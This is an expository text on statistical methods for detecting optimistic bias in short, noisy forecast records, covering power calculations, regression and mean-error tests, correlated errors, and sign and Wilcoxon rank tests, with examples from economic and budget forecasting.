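# Detecting Optimistic Bias in Short, Noisy Forecast Records

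## What optimism means in a forecast record, and how noise hides it

Optimistic bias in forecasting is a systematic tendency to predict that events will happen earlier, or that abilities will reach a higher level, than they do. Researchers look for it by comparing a forecaster's past predictions with what happened. Several hundred comparable predictions would usually be enough to show whether a forecaster is biased, but most forecasters leave far fewer. Outcomes also vary widely around even good forecasts, so a run of disappointments can occur by chance. This problem affects forecasts of construction schedules, government budgets, new technologies and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

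Suppose a forecaster predicted dates for ten events that have all now happened. Six came late, by 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 years, and four came early, by 3, 2, 2 and 1 years. On average, the events came 1.2 years later than predicted. This could be a sign of optimism, or it could be bad luck, since ten forecasts with individual misses of up to five years can easily average a year or so late by chance. Which explanation is more plausible depends on how widely the misses are scattered and how many forecasts there are.

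### Errors, bias and noise

A forecast error is the signed difference between forecast and outcome. Statisticians often subtract in one fixed order. For example, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget and economic projections for the US Congress, reviewed its economic forecasts by subtracting the actual value from the projected value throughout, so a positive error meant an overestimate (CBO 2017). This convention is misleading for dates, because someone who predicted 2030 for an event that happened in 2027 overestimated the date but was too cautious.

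The order of subtraction should depend on the quantity, so that a positive error always means the forecast was too optimistic. For a date, the error is the actual date minus the predicted date, so a forecast of 2025 for something that happened in 2028 has an error of +3 years. For a level of capability, the error is the predicted level minus the actual level, so a forecast of 90% for a system that scores 75% on an exam has an error of +15 points. CBO (2026) also changes the order by quantity. It subtracts the actual amount from the projected amount for spending and revenue, and the projected amount from the actual amount for deficits.

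A forecast is optimistic in this sense if it predicts an event earlier than it happens, whether or not anyone wants it to happen. A forecaster who dreads a new weapon, expects it in 2027 and sees it arrive in 2030 has made an optimistic error of three years.

Bias is the average error a forecaster would show over an unlimited number of similar forecasts. Nobody observes it directly, so the 1.2 years in the example is only an estimate. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend thinking of the true effect in an experiment similarly, as what an infinitely large sample would show, and add that one must be able to imagine such a sample. A forecast record may not meet that condition. If it mixes software releases due in a few months with power stations due in thirty years, it's unclear what "similar forecasts" would be, and the forecaster may not have a single bias.

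Noise is the spread of the errors around the bias, measured by the standard deviation σ. For the ten errors above, σ is almost exactly 3 years. A forecaster can have a large bias with no noise, or the reverse. CBO (2007) measured bias by the mean error and warned that overestimates and underestimates cancel in it, so a small mean can come from small errors or from large ones that balance. CBO (2023) calls the absence of bias "centeredness", though a well-centred forecaster may still miss every date by years.

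### The slip ratio

Errors in years are hard to compare when forecasts cover different lengths of time. Missing by two years is much worse on a one-year forecast than on a twenty-year forecast. The slip ratio accounts for this by dividing the actual wait by the predicted wait, both counted from the day of the forecast. If someone predicts two years and the wait is four, the slip ratio is 2, the same as if they predict ten and the wait is twenty.

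Averaging plain ratios can mislead, though. If one event takes twice the predicted time (a ratio of 2) and another takes half (a ratio of 0.5), the average is 1.25, which looks like optimism even though the two misses mirror each other. The natural logarithms of the ratios, +0.69 and −0.69, cancel and average to zero. An exactly right forecast has a ratio of 1 and a logarithm of zero, and a positive logarithm still means lateness.

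Erdely (2015), in *Backtesting forecast accuracy*, built a test on the logarithm of observed over forecast values and applied it to an insurer's predictions of claims. Twenty ratios had a geometric mean (the average of the logarithms, converted back) of 1.08, so claims typically ran about 8% above forecast. The measure has no units, as *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) points out, so forecasts with short and long horizons can share one average. Using logarithms matters because such outcomes are skewed, and a few enormous overruns dominate the plain mean. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, found a median ratio of 1 but a mean of 1.81 in one set of software tasks.

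The slip ratio applies to waiting times but not to exam scores, and it is unstable when the predicted wait is close to zero. Adding 1 to both quantities before taking the ratio, a common fix described in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), is a poor choice for waiting times because the result then depends on whether they are measured in months or years.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

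A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a claim that the evidence might lead the analyst to reject. Here the null hypothesis is that the forecaster has no optimistic bias, meaning that the true average error is zero or below. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothesis of this form as one-sided and rejects the common advice that every test should be two-sided. The test should be one-sided if the practical question has a direction, but the analyst must choose that direction before looking at the errors.

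The average of several independent errors varies less than a single error. If each error has standard deviation σ, the average of n errors has standard deviation σ/√n, called the standard error. For ten forecasts with noise of 3 years, the standard error is 3/√10, or about 0.95 years, so the observed average of 1.2 years is about 1.26 standard errors above zero.

The p-value turns that distance into the probability of an average error at least as large as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. In the example it is about 0.10, which means that an unbiased forecaster with this much noise would average 1.2 years late or worse about one time in ten. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so the result from these ten forecasts is not significant.

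A p-value is calculated by assuming that the forecaster is unbiased, so a p-value of 0.10 can't mean that the forecaster has a 10% chance of being unbiased. This mistake is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found it and several related misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training.

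Power is the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size when that bias exists. An analyst can compute it before any forecast resolves, but must first choose a bias size worth detecting and assume a plausible level of noise.

### How many forecasts a test needs

We write b for the true bias and assume the average error follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the average error is significant when it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 1.645σ/√n, because 5% of a normal distribution's area lies beyond that point.

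If the forecaster really has bias b, the average errors of repeated records would scatter around b and not around zero. For 80% of them to clear the threshold, b must lie 0.842 standard errors above it, since 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. Putting the two distances together gives

b = (1.645 + 0.842) × σ/√n

and solving for n gives

n = 2.487² × (σ/b)² ≈ 6.2(σ/b)².

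With a bias of 1 year and noise of 3 years, σ/b is 3, its square is 9, and the test needs about 56 forecasts. A forecaster with four resolved predictions a year would take fourteen years to supply them. A two-sided test would need 71 forecasts. PNNL's *One-Sample t-Test Design*, a guide to environmental sampling from a US national laboratory, gives the same formula with a small extra term because σ must be estimated from the data, which raises 56 to 57.

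A short record can reveal gross optimism but usually not moderate optimism, because the number of forecasts needed is proportional to the square of the ratio of noise to bias. Halving the bias quadruples the number needed, so detecting six months of optimism against the same noise would take about 223 forecasts. The same arithmetic works for logarithms of slip ratios. Suppose these logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of the ratios fall within a factor of 2.7 of the forecaster's typical ratio. Thirteen forecasts would then be enough to detect optimism in someone whose events typically take twice as long as predicted, while a typical overrun of 50% would need 38.

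All these counts assume independent errors. PNNL lists uncorrelated values as one of the conditions for its formula. If a single surprise can throw off several forecasts at once, they carry less information than the same number of independent forecasts.

With ten forecasts, as in the example, the average error must exceed 1.645 × 0.95, or about 1.56 years, to be significant. If the true bias is 1 year, this happens only about 28% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other record lengths, with a true bias of 1 year and noise of 3 years.

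| Independent forecasts | Smallest significant average error (years) | Power | Mean of the significant averages (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.21 | 18% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 28% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.10 | 44% | 1.6 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 57% | 1.4 |
| 56 | 0.66 | 80% | 1.1 |

### Why significant results from short records exaggerate

The last column of the table implies that a significant result can greatly overstate the bias, even when the test is valid. With ten forecasts, the average error must be at least 1.56 years to reach significance. If the true bias is 1 year, every significant result therefore overstates it by at least 56%, and the significant results average 2.1 years, more than double the true bias.

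Gelman and Carlin call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. For a two-sided test, they put it at a harmless 1.12 at 80% power and find that it becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. This is because power is 50% when the significance threshold equals the true bias. With less power, the threshold is above the true bias, so an accurate estimate can't be significant. The forecaster here reaches 50% power at 25 forecasts.

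Their main example comes from a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, against 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant, but its standard error was 3.3 points, so nothing smaller than about 6.5 points could have been significant. The literature on sex ratios at birth made a true difference above 1 point very hard to believe. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from that survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign about one time in five. Randomised trials can have low power too. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimated a median power of 13% for the trials it examined, which implies an exaggeration ratio of about 2.9.

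Gelman and Carlin insist that the bias used in such a calculation should come from outside the record. In the forecasting example, suppose an analyst gets a significant average of 2.1 years from ten forecasts and uses it to calculate the test's power. Because that average exaggerates the true bias, the analyst would get a power of around 73%, when the real power was 28%.

*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the exaggeration ratio doesn't help researchers design or interpret studies, and prefers a few alternatives, including the critical effect size. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* defines this as the smallest effect that can reach significance given the sample size, the level of the test and the test statistic. In the example, it is 1.56 years. It has the advantage of depending only on the record length and the noise, whereas the "more than double" figure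 assumes a true bias of 1 year. If the true bias were 3 years, a significant result from ten forecasts would hardly exaggerate it. But readers can use the critical value as a warning only if they have a view about which biases are plausible, so the two approaches seem closer than the dispute suggests. Neither gives a reason to discard a significant result. An unbiased forecaster would produce one only 5% of the time, so the result is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size.

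### What a non-significant result leaves open

Most short records will give no significant result, which is only weak evidence that a forecaster is unbiased. Suppose 200 forecasters make ten forecasts each, and half the forecasters are unbiased while the other half have a bias of 1 year. The test would flag about 28 of the biased forecasters and 5 of the unbiased ones. Of the 167 who pass, 72 are biased, so passing lowers the chance that a given forecaster is biased only from 50% to 43%. With 56 forecasts each, it would fall to about 17%.

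Several non-significant results can together be evidence of bias. Greenland and colleagues describe five independent studies, each with a p-value of 0.10. None is significant, yet combining them by a standard method gives an overall p-value of 0.01. Similarly, records like the one in the example from five forecasters would together be fairly strong evidence that at least one of them is optimistic, even though no single record would be significant.

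A confidence interval avoids much of this confusion. It is the range of biases that the test doesn't reject at a chosen level when we run it against every possible bias instead of only zero. The 90% interval corresponds to the one-sided 5% test, so its lower end is above zero when the test detects optimism. For the ten forecasts, the interval is 1.2 ± 1.56 years, or roughly −0.4 to 2.8 years. It includes both zero and 2.4 years, which are equally far from the observed average of 1.2, so the record fits a bias of 2.4 years as well as it fits no bias.

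Now compare someone with 100 forecasts, the same noise, and an average error of 0.2 years. This average is also not statistically significant, but its interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.7 years, which excludes a bias of 1 year. This record shows that any optimism is small, whereas the first forecaster's record shows very little, and a reader who saw only the significance verdicts could not tell them apart. Gelman (2016) goes further in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, saying that he would rather not summarise results by statistical significance at all, even though his paper with Carlin supplies tools for doing so.

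Across many valid records, 90% of the 90% intervals would contain the true bias. This does not guarantee that any particular interval contains it, and the rate no longer holds if people publish intervals only for the forecasters who reach significance. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that intervals filtered in this way contain the truth less often than their stated level when power is below 50%. With ten forecasts and a true bias of 1 year, the 90% intervals for significant results contain the true value only 82% of the time. Reporting the interval for every forecaster examined, including those whose records look unremarkable, avoids this problem.

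## Testing the average error, 1969 to 1990

Economists developed the standard tests for forecast bias between the late 1960s and 1990, mostly using predictions of inflation and national output. Those forecasts worked well for testing because they came out regularly and official statistics later supplied the outcomes. The tests are simple, and most of the later work examined how a short record can make an unbiased forecaster look biased.

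### The t-test on the mean error

The calculations so far treated the noise σ as known. In practice an analyst estimates it from the same few errors, and the estimate can be too low by chance. The t-test allows for this. It divides the average error ē by its estimated standard error,

t = ē / (s/√n),

where s is the standard deviation of the n observed errors. The analyst then compares t with a distribution that has fatter tails than the normal one and approaches it as n grows. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the threshold is 2.13 for five errors and 1.83 for ten, against 1.645 when σ is known.

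The ten forecasts in the earlier example had an average error of 1.2 years, and s is 3.05 years, so t is about 1.25. The p-value rises from 0.10 to about 0.12, and the average error needed for significance rises from 1.56 to 1.77 years. These changes are small. The test's other main assumption, that the errors are independent, is a much bigger problem.

### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

An average can hide a pattern. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed plotting each outcome against its forecast and fitting a straight line through the points:

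A = α + βP + v.

Here P is the forecast, A is the outcome and v is the residual. If every forecast were exact, all the points would lie on the 45-degree line through the origin, which Mincer and Zarnowitz call the line of perfect forecasts. Real points scatter, but the fitted line should still match the 45-degree line apart from sampling error. The joint null hypothesis is therefore that the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1.

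An F-test checks both values together by comparing the squared errors of the original forecasts with the squared errors that remain after the fitted line corrects those forecasts. If the correction removes more error than chance would explain, the test rejects the null hypothesis.

Bias is one fault that could cause a rejection, and Mincer and Zarnowitz distinguish it from inefficiency. Forecasts are inefficient, in their sense, if the errors are correlated with them, so that the slope differs from 1. They split the mean squared error accordingly:

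mean squared error = (mean error)² + (1 − β)² × (variance of the forecasts) + residual variance.

The forecaster could have removed the first part by shifting every forecast by a constant, and the second by stretching or compressing the forecasts around their average. No straight-line correction could have removed the third.

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied this to business forecasts of the US economy from 1953 to 1963, with ten or eleven annual forecasts in each set. The joint test rejected in most cases, mainly because the forecasters had predicted too little growth. In one set, predicted consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion while actual spending averaged $296.4 billion, and the mean error accounted for 76% of the mean squared error. They counted results as significant at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

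### A rejection without bias

The joint test can reject when the average error is exactly zero. Suppose a forecaster predicted the waiting times for eight events, in years:

| Predicted wait | Actual wait | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 8 | 6 | −2 |

The errors sum to zero, so t is zero and the t-test detects no optimism. But the fitted line has an intercept of 2.7 years and a slope of 0.40, which means the forecaster was too hopeful about events expected soon and too cautious about distant ones. The F statistic is 14.3, well above the 5% threshold of 5.14, and an unbiased and efficient forecaster would produce a value that large only about one time in 200. The slope accounts for 83% of the mean squared error.

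Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, pointed out that an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. The reason follows from averaging both sides of the regression. The average outcome is α plus β times the average forecast, so

mean error = α + (β − 1) × (average forecast).

The average error is zero whenever α equals (1 − β) times the average forecast. α = 0 with β = 1 meets this condition, but so do other combinations. In the table, 1 − β is 0.60 and the average forecast is 4.5 years, so their product equals the intercept of 2.7.

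Unbiasedness requires only that the mean error be zero. Economists often test this by regressing the errors on a constant, which they call the Holden-Peel test. Cook (2016) notes that the estimated constant is just the mean error. Ericsson, in *Testing for and Estimating Arbitrarily Time-varying Forecast Bias*, traces both this test and the joint test to Mincer and Zarnowitz.

The mean error is therefore the first thing to check for optimism, and the regression adds information about where the errors lie. A slope below 1 can result from random noise in the forecasts, even if the forecaster has no particular misconception about near and distant events. The longest forecasts will tend to be ones that the noise lengthened, so the outcomes will tend to come sooner than predicted.

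### When errors influence later forecasts

The regression also has a technical weakness in short records. Economists used it and related regressions to test whether forecasts were rational. As Runkle and Keane explain in *Are Economic Forecasts Rational?*, this means checking whether the errors were predictable from information the forecasters had at the time. An analyst regresses the errors on a piece of that information and rejects rationality if the slope differs significantly from zero.

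In *Do We Reject Too Often?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1985) found by simulation that such tests reject true models too often when each value in the series involved stays close to the one before. In another version of the paper, they describe the distortion as extreme at the sample sizes common in applied work.

The problem comes from feedback. If an event arrives unexpectedly late, the forecaster may lengthen the next several forecasts, which raises the average forecast over the whole record. The forecasts made before the surprise, which are the ones paired with the late event, then look short compared with that average. The regression therefore tends to link short forecasts with lateness, even though the forecaster could not have foreseen the surprise.

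Campbell and Dufour (1991), in *Over-rejections in rational expectations models*, measured the effect in simulated records of 100 observations each. With no feedback, a test at the nominal 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis 5.2% of the time. With strong feedback, the rate was 8.1% for a slow-moving series and 18.4% for an even slower one.

The joint test has the same problem. In *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Webb simulated 1,000 random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus an independent surprise. Webb used the current value as the forecast of the next, which is the best possible forecast for such a series. The joint test at the 5% level indicated bias in 189 of the 1,000 series, rather than the expected 50 or so.

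The errors in Webb's simulation are independent draws with an average of zero, so a t-test on the mean error would have rejected at the correct rate. This is a second reason to start with the mean error when the record is short, since the regression needs more data and its p-values are less reliable.

### Overlapping forecasts and shared surprises

The t-test assumes that errors are independent, but forecast errors often are not, partly because forecasts overlap. A person who predicts three years ahead, every year, has three forecasts open at any time, and a surprise in one year affects all of them. Ericsson notes that, for this reason, errors from forecasts more than one step ahead will generally be correlated over time.

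Suppose each three-year error is the sum of three independent yearly surprises of equal size. Consecutive forecasts share two of the three, so their errors have a correlation of 2/3. Forecasts made two years apart share one, so their errors have a correlation of 1/3. If σ² is the variance of a single error, the average error of ten such forecasts has a variance of 0.27σ², compared with 0.10σ² for ten independent ones. The ten forecasts carry about as much information as 3.7 independent forecasts.

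The other cause is a surprise that hits many forecasters, or many forecasts by one person, at once. An oil shock makes almost every inflation forecast for that year too low. Let every pair among n errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² each and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

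With m independent errors the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Twenty forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to m = 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent forecasts. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 20 forecasts to the equivalent of 6.9.

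With 20 errors, ρ = 0.5 and no bias, a one-sided t-test that ignores this correlation would find optimism about 35% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. The analyst could not detect the problem from the 20 errors alone, because a surprise that affects all of them equally shifts their average without widening their spread. To distinguish a shared surprise from a bias, the analyst needs forecasts whose outcomes occurred at many different times.

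Most early studies had rejected the rationality of professional inflation forecasts. In *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, Keane and Runkle (1990) used individual forecasts from a panel of professionals and calculated standard errors that allowed for correlation between different forecasters' errors. They didn't reject rationality. They also changed other parts of the test, including the data used as outcomes, so the different result can't be attributed to the adjustment for correlation alone.

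### Correcting for dependence

Newey and West's widely used correction takes the usual estimate of the average error's variance and adds estimated covariances between errors one period apart, two periods apart and so on, giving less weight to longer gaps. If late events tend to follow late events, the standard error grows, so the same average error is weaker evidence of bias. Corrections for panels, such as Keane and Runkle's, also add the covariances between forecasters' errors.

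These methods work well in large samples but usually underestimate the standard error in small ones, for two reasons. They estimate the covariances from very few pairs of errors, and they measure each error from the record's own average, which already includes part of the errors' shared movement.

For the ten overlapping forecasts, the true variance of the average error is 0.27σ². The ordinary formula would estimate it at 0.08σ² on average. The Newey-West formula, with two lags to match the overlap, would give 0.12σ² on average. This corrects only about a fifth of the shortfall, so a test that uses it would still reject far too often.

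Discarding data can be safer. Keeping only the first, fourth, seventh and tenth forecasts leaves four errors that share no yearly surprises. Their average has a variance of 0.25σ², slightly below that of the full ten, and the ordinary t-test is valid for them. With only four errors, the threshold for t rises to 2.35, which accurately reflects how little information the record contains. This method fixes the problem of overlapping forecasts but doesn't help when 20 people all forecast the same event.

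### The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts

These tests disagreed in a recent application to real data. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, collected the central bank's forecasts for half-yearly periods from 1999 to 2024. They had between 25 and 45 inflation forecasts at each horizon, from the current quarter to four quarters ahead, and used Newey-West standard errors throughout.

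The mean-error test didn't reject at the 5% level at any horizon. The joint test rejected only at the four-quarter horizon, where the 26 forecasts gave an intercept of 1.56 and a slope of 0.42. Inflation at that horizon exceeded the forecast by an average of only 0.13 percentage points (p = 0.76). Consistent with Holden and Peel's argument, the high intercept and low slope nearly offset each other at the average forecast of 2.46%, since 1.56 − (1 − 0.42) × 2.46 = 0.13.

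The bank's growth forecasts show that the joint test can also miss a bias. Four quarters ahead, the bank overpredicted growth by 0.33 points on average, and the mean-error test rejected unbiasedness with a p-value of 0.04. The joint test, which also tests the slope, gave a p-value of 0.06.

Seong and Lee suspected that the inflation errors were cancelling out. The bank's official inflation target was at or near 3% for much of the period and has been 2% since 2016, and the longer-range forecasts tended to drift towards the target. The bank overpredicted inflation between 2013 and 2016, when it was below target, and underpredicted it in 2021 and 2022, when it was above. Seong and Lee therefore estimated separate mean errors for forecasts made when inflation was below target and those made when it was above. The test rejected unbiasedness at one quarter and three quarters ahead, with overprediction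 below the target and underprediction above it.

The pattern is plausible, and the authors cite similar results for the European Central Bank, but its statistical strength is harder to judge. The errors keep the same sign for years, so the effective number of forecasts is well below the nominal number. At three quarters ahead, the split leaves 15 forecasts in one group and 10 in the other. When Seong and Lee ran the regression on the group of 10 alone, the test statistic was 88, compared with the roughly 6 needed for significance at the 5% level. A value that extreme from ten observations may reflect an underestimated standard error as much as a strong bias.

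Seong and Lee also checked whether knowledge of past errors could have improved the forecasts. Adding the recent average error to each new forecast increased the typical error by more than 20% at every horizon from 2020 to early 2024. Carrying forward only part of the latest error did better. It reduced the typical error one quarter ahead by 26% between 2016 and 2019, but increased it by 4% after that. This second method made the forecasts worse at three of the four horizons examined after 2020, although Seong and Lee describe its gains as consistent.

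Webb had found something similar with the inflation forecasts of Wharton Econometrics, a commercial forecasting firm. The joint test indicated that they were biased over 1970 to 1984. Webb then corrected each forecast using only the errors known at the time, which made the forecasts slightly less accurate. Past errors should help to correct a lasting bias. When they don't, either the bias has changed or the test result was due to chance.

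### The choice of period

The result of a bias test can depend on the period studied. Croushore (2012), in *Comment*, applied the mean-error test to inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running US survey. He kept the starting date at 1971 and varied the end date, then kept the end date at 2008 and varied the start. Some periods showed a significant bias and others didn't. Croushore points out that the survey's starting date was an accident. If it had begun five or ten years later, researchers would have tested a different record.

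Cook gives a simple demonstration with US property crime, using each year's rate as the forecast for the next. Over 1960 to 2012, the average error was 22 crimes per 100,000 people, with a p-value of 0.45. From 1960 to 1980, when crime was rising, the forecasts were too low by an average of 181. From 1991 to 2012, when it was falling, they were too high by an average of 101. Both errors were highly significant, but they largely cancel over the full record, which makes the forecasts look unbiased.

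Ericsson tests for bias that changes over time without specifying the biased periods in advance. His method gives each year its own possible bias, tests the years in blocks, and keeps the biases that are significant. He applied it to three US government forecasts of federal debt, each with 29 annual values. Standard tests mostly found no bias, but his method found large biases around turning points in the economy, including 2001 to 2003 and 2008 to 2011. A bias confined to one year is hard to distinguish from a large surprise in that year, and Ericsson acknowledges that interpreting such results requires outside information.

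A short period can also leave out rare outcomes. Webb calls this the peso problem, after a long period in which traders priced in a devaluation of the Mexican peso that had not yet happened. Their forecasts looked biased until it did. The absence of a rare outcome can also hide optimism. Suppose each of a forecaster's projects has a 5% chance of a twenty-year delay, which the forecaster ignores, and the forecasts are otherwise unbiased. The forecasts are too early by one year on average, but about 60% of records with ten independent projects would contain no such delay.

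### The choice of outcome data

Even when the period is fixed, the analyst has to choose which version of the data to test the forecasts against. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of inflation or output and then revise it, sometimes for years. Webb found that the first estimates of US inflation in the 1970s were biased predictors of the revised figures. Regressing the revised figures on the first estimates gave an intercept of 2.95 and a slope of 0.67, and a joint test decisively rejected the hypothesis of a zero intercept and a slope of one. A forecaster who predicted every first estimate perfectly would therefore have failed the same test against the revised data.

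Using the first release, as Keane and Runkle did, does not always make forecasters look less biased. Croushore repeated his test with three versions of the outcome: the first release, the last figure before a major change of method, and the latest figure available. He found significant bias in many more periods with the first release than with either of the others. Revised figures do not always favor forecasters either, so an analyst who tries several versions and reports one can steer the result, perhaps without noticing. Forecasts of dates raise the same issue when an event has more than one reasonable date, such as a product's announcement, first delivery and general release. The analyst should choose one of them, along with the start and end of the record, before calculating any errors.

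## Sign and rank tests for short records, 1995

In the spring of 1994, Canada's federal deficit turned out to be $45 billion, after the government had forecast $35 billion during the previous autumn's election campaign. *An Empirical Analysis of the Canadian Budget Process* (Campbell and Ghysels, 1995) examined whether the Department of Finance habitually made such errors. Consistent data for most parts of the budget went back only to 1976, which gave 17 annual forecasts, but there were only 11 for unemployment insurance.

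Campbell and Ghysels argued that regressions could mislead in records this short. In small samples, the p-value of a t-test or a regression is reliable only if the errors are roughly normal with a constant spread. A few outliers can hide a real bias, and feedback from past errors can make efficient forecasts look inefficient, as Mankiw and Shapiro had found. Campbell and Ghysels therefore used exact tests, which calculate p-values by counting equally likely cases. If the assumptions of such a test hold, its p-values are reliable for any number of forecasts.

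### The sign test

Suppose a forecaster predicted six dates and missed them by +7, +5, +4, +3, +2 and −1 years. The sign test ignores the sizes of the errors and counts the positive ones, which are optimistic. Here there are five. Under the null hypothesis, each error is equally likely to fall on either side of zero, so the count behaves like the number of heads in six coin tosses. Six tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. Six of these have exactly five heads and one has six, so the p-value is 7/64, or 0.109, which isn't significant.

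For k optimistic errors among n forecasts, the one-sided p-value is

p = [C(n,k) + C(n,k+1) + … + C(n,n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n errors. The table gives the smallest significant count for three record lengths.

| Forecasts | Optimistic errors needed | p-value | p-value with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.011 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 15 | 0.021 | 0.058 |

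The sign test assumes that the errors are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, each has a median of zero. Their distributions can differ in spread and shape, so a six-month forecast and a thirty-year forecast can go into the same count. The test checks for median bias, a tendency to be late more than half the time. Skewed delays can produce a positive average error without median bias, or the reverse.

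With four forecasts or fewer, no result can be significant at the 5% level, since even four optimistic errors out of four give a p-value of 0.0625. The test is also too strict for longer records, though less so. With ten forecasts, eight optimistic errors just miss the 5% level, so the test requires nine and flags an unbiased forecaster only 1.1% of the time. This strictness makes real bias harder to detect. The forecaster in the earlier examples, with a bias of 1 year and normal noise of 3 years, makes optimistic errors 63% of the time. The sign test would detect this bias 7% of the time with ten forecasts and 19% of the time with 20, compared with 28% and 44% for the test on the average error with known noise.

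Coleman (1999), in *Nonparametric Tests for Bias in Estimates and Forecasts*, suggests using the test to monitor a new series, since the probability that its first five errors all have the same sign is only 1/32. That figure is correct if the analyst chose the sign in advance, but the probability is 1/16 if either sign would have counted. A run of five is also much weaker evidence when the analyst finds it by searching a longer record. An unbiased forecaster who makes 20 independent forecasts has about a one in four chance of making five optimistic errors in a row at some point.

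Forecasts that were exactly right have no sign. HELM's *Non-parametric Statistics* (2008), a workbook for engineering students, describes either dropping them or counting them in favour of the null hypothesis. The choice can decide the result. If seven of ten events came late, one came early and two arrived in the predicted year, dropping the exact forecasts leaves seven out of eight and a p-value of 0.035. Counting them as not late gives seven out of ten and a p-value of 0.17. Recording dates by month would avoid most of these ties.

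### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The sign test treats a seven-year delay and a two-year delay alike. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses some of the information about size, by ranking the errors from the smallest to the largest without regard to sign and then restoring the signs:

| Error (years) | −1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 | +7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sign | − | + | + | + | + | + |

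The ranks of the negative errors add up to 1, and those of the positive errors to 20. Without optimism, all 64 ways of assigning signs to the six ranks would be equally likely. Only two give a negative total of 1 or less: no minus signs, or a minus sign on rank 1 alone. The p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, so the optimism is significant under this test but not under the sign test. The results differ because the only early event was also the smallest miss, and the sign test ignores the size of errors.

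The extra power requires the further assumption that the errors are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis. Large misses must be as likely to be early as late for positive and negative signs to be equally likely at every rank. Errors of equal size share the average of their ranks.

The optimism in these six errors is also significant under a t-test, with t = 2.99 against a threshold of 2.02. If the event that came seven years late had come forty years late instead, the record would look worse for the forecaster, but t would fall to 1.40 and no longer be significant, because the longer delay raises the estimated noise proportionally more than the average error. As that delay grows further, t approaches 1. The sign and Wilcoxon results would not change.

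For the ten forecasts with an average error of 1.2 years, the p-values are 0.12 (t-test), 0.14 (Wilcoxon) and 0.38 (sign test). None shows significant optimism. The sign test's p-value is much higher than the others because only six of the ten errors were optimistic.

### How the tests performed on simulated records

Campbell and Ghysels compared the tests on simulated records of 20 errors, roughly the length of the budget records. For each type of error, they generated 5,000 records and counted how often each test rejected the hypothesis that the errors were centred on zero.

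| Simulated errors | t-test | Wilcoxon test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a mean of 0.4 | Most powerful | Almost as powerful | Somewhat less powerful |
| Cauchy, with a median above or below zero | Much weaker | Strong | Equally strong |
| Chi-squared with 4 degrees of freedom, shifted to a median of zero | Rejects too often | Rejects too often | Correct rate |
| Normal with a non-zero mean, variance rising from 1 to 16 for the last five errors | Little power | Much better | Similar to Wilcoxon |

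The Cauchy distribution looks like a normal curve, but its tails are so heavy that its mean doesn't exist. Records drawn from it regularly contain errors like the forty-year delay, which severely weaken the t-test. The jump in variance has a similar effect because the five noisy forecasts at the end obscure the evidence from the fifteen precise ones before them.

Campbell and Ghysels concluded from these results that sign and rank tests had very good reasons in their favor and very little disadvantage. That seems right for the Wilcoxon test, but the sign test's disadvantage is larger than they suggest. Reineke, Baggett and Elfessi (2003), in *A Note on the Effect of Skewness, Kurtosis, and Shifting*, ran 250,000 simulations for each setting. With 20 normal errors and a bias of half a standard deviation, the sign test detected the bias 58% of the time and the t-test 72% of the time. The sign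 test fell even further behind when errors had thin tails. Few errors then lie close to zero, so a moderate bias changes few signs.

The chi-squared errors are skewed to the right, so shifting their median to zero leaves their mean at about +0.64. Rejecting a mean of zero was therefore correct, and the t-test "rejects too often" only if the hypothesis concerns the median.

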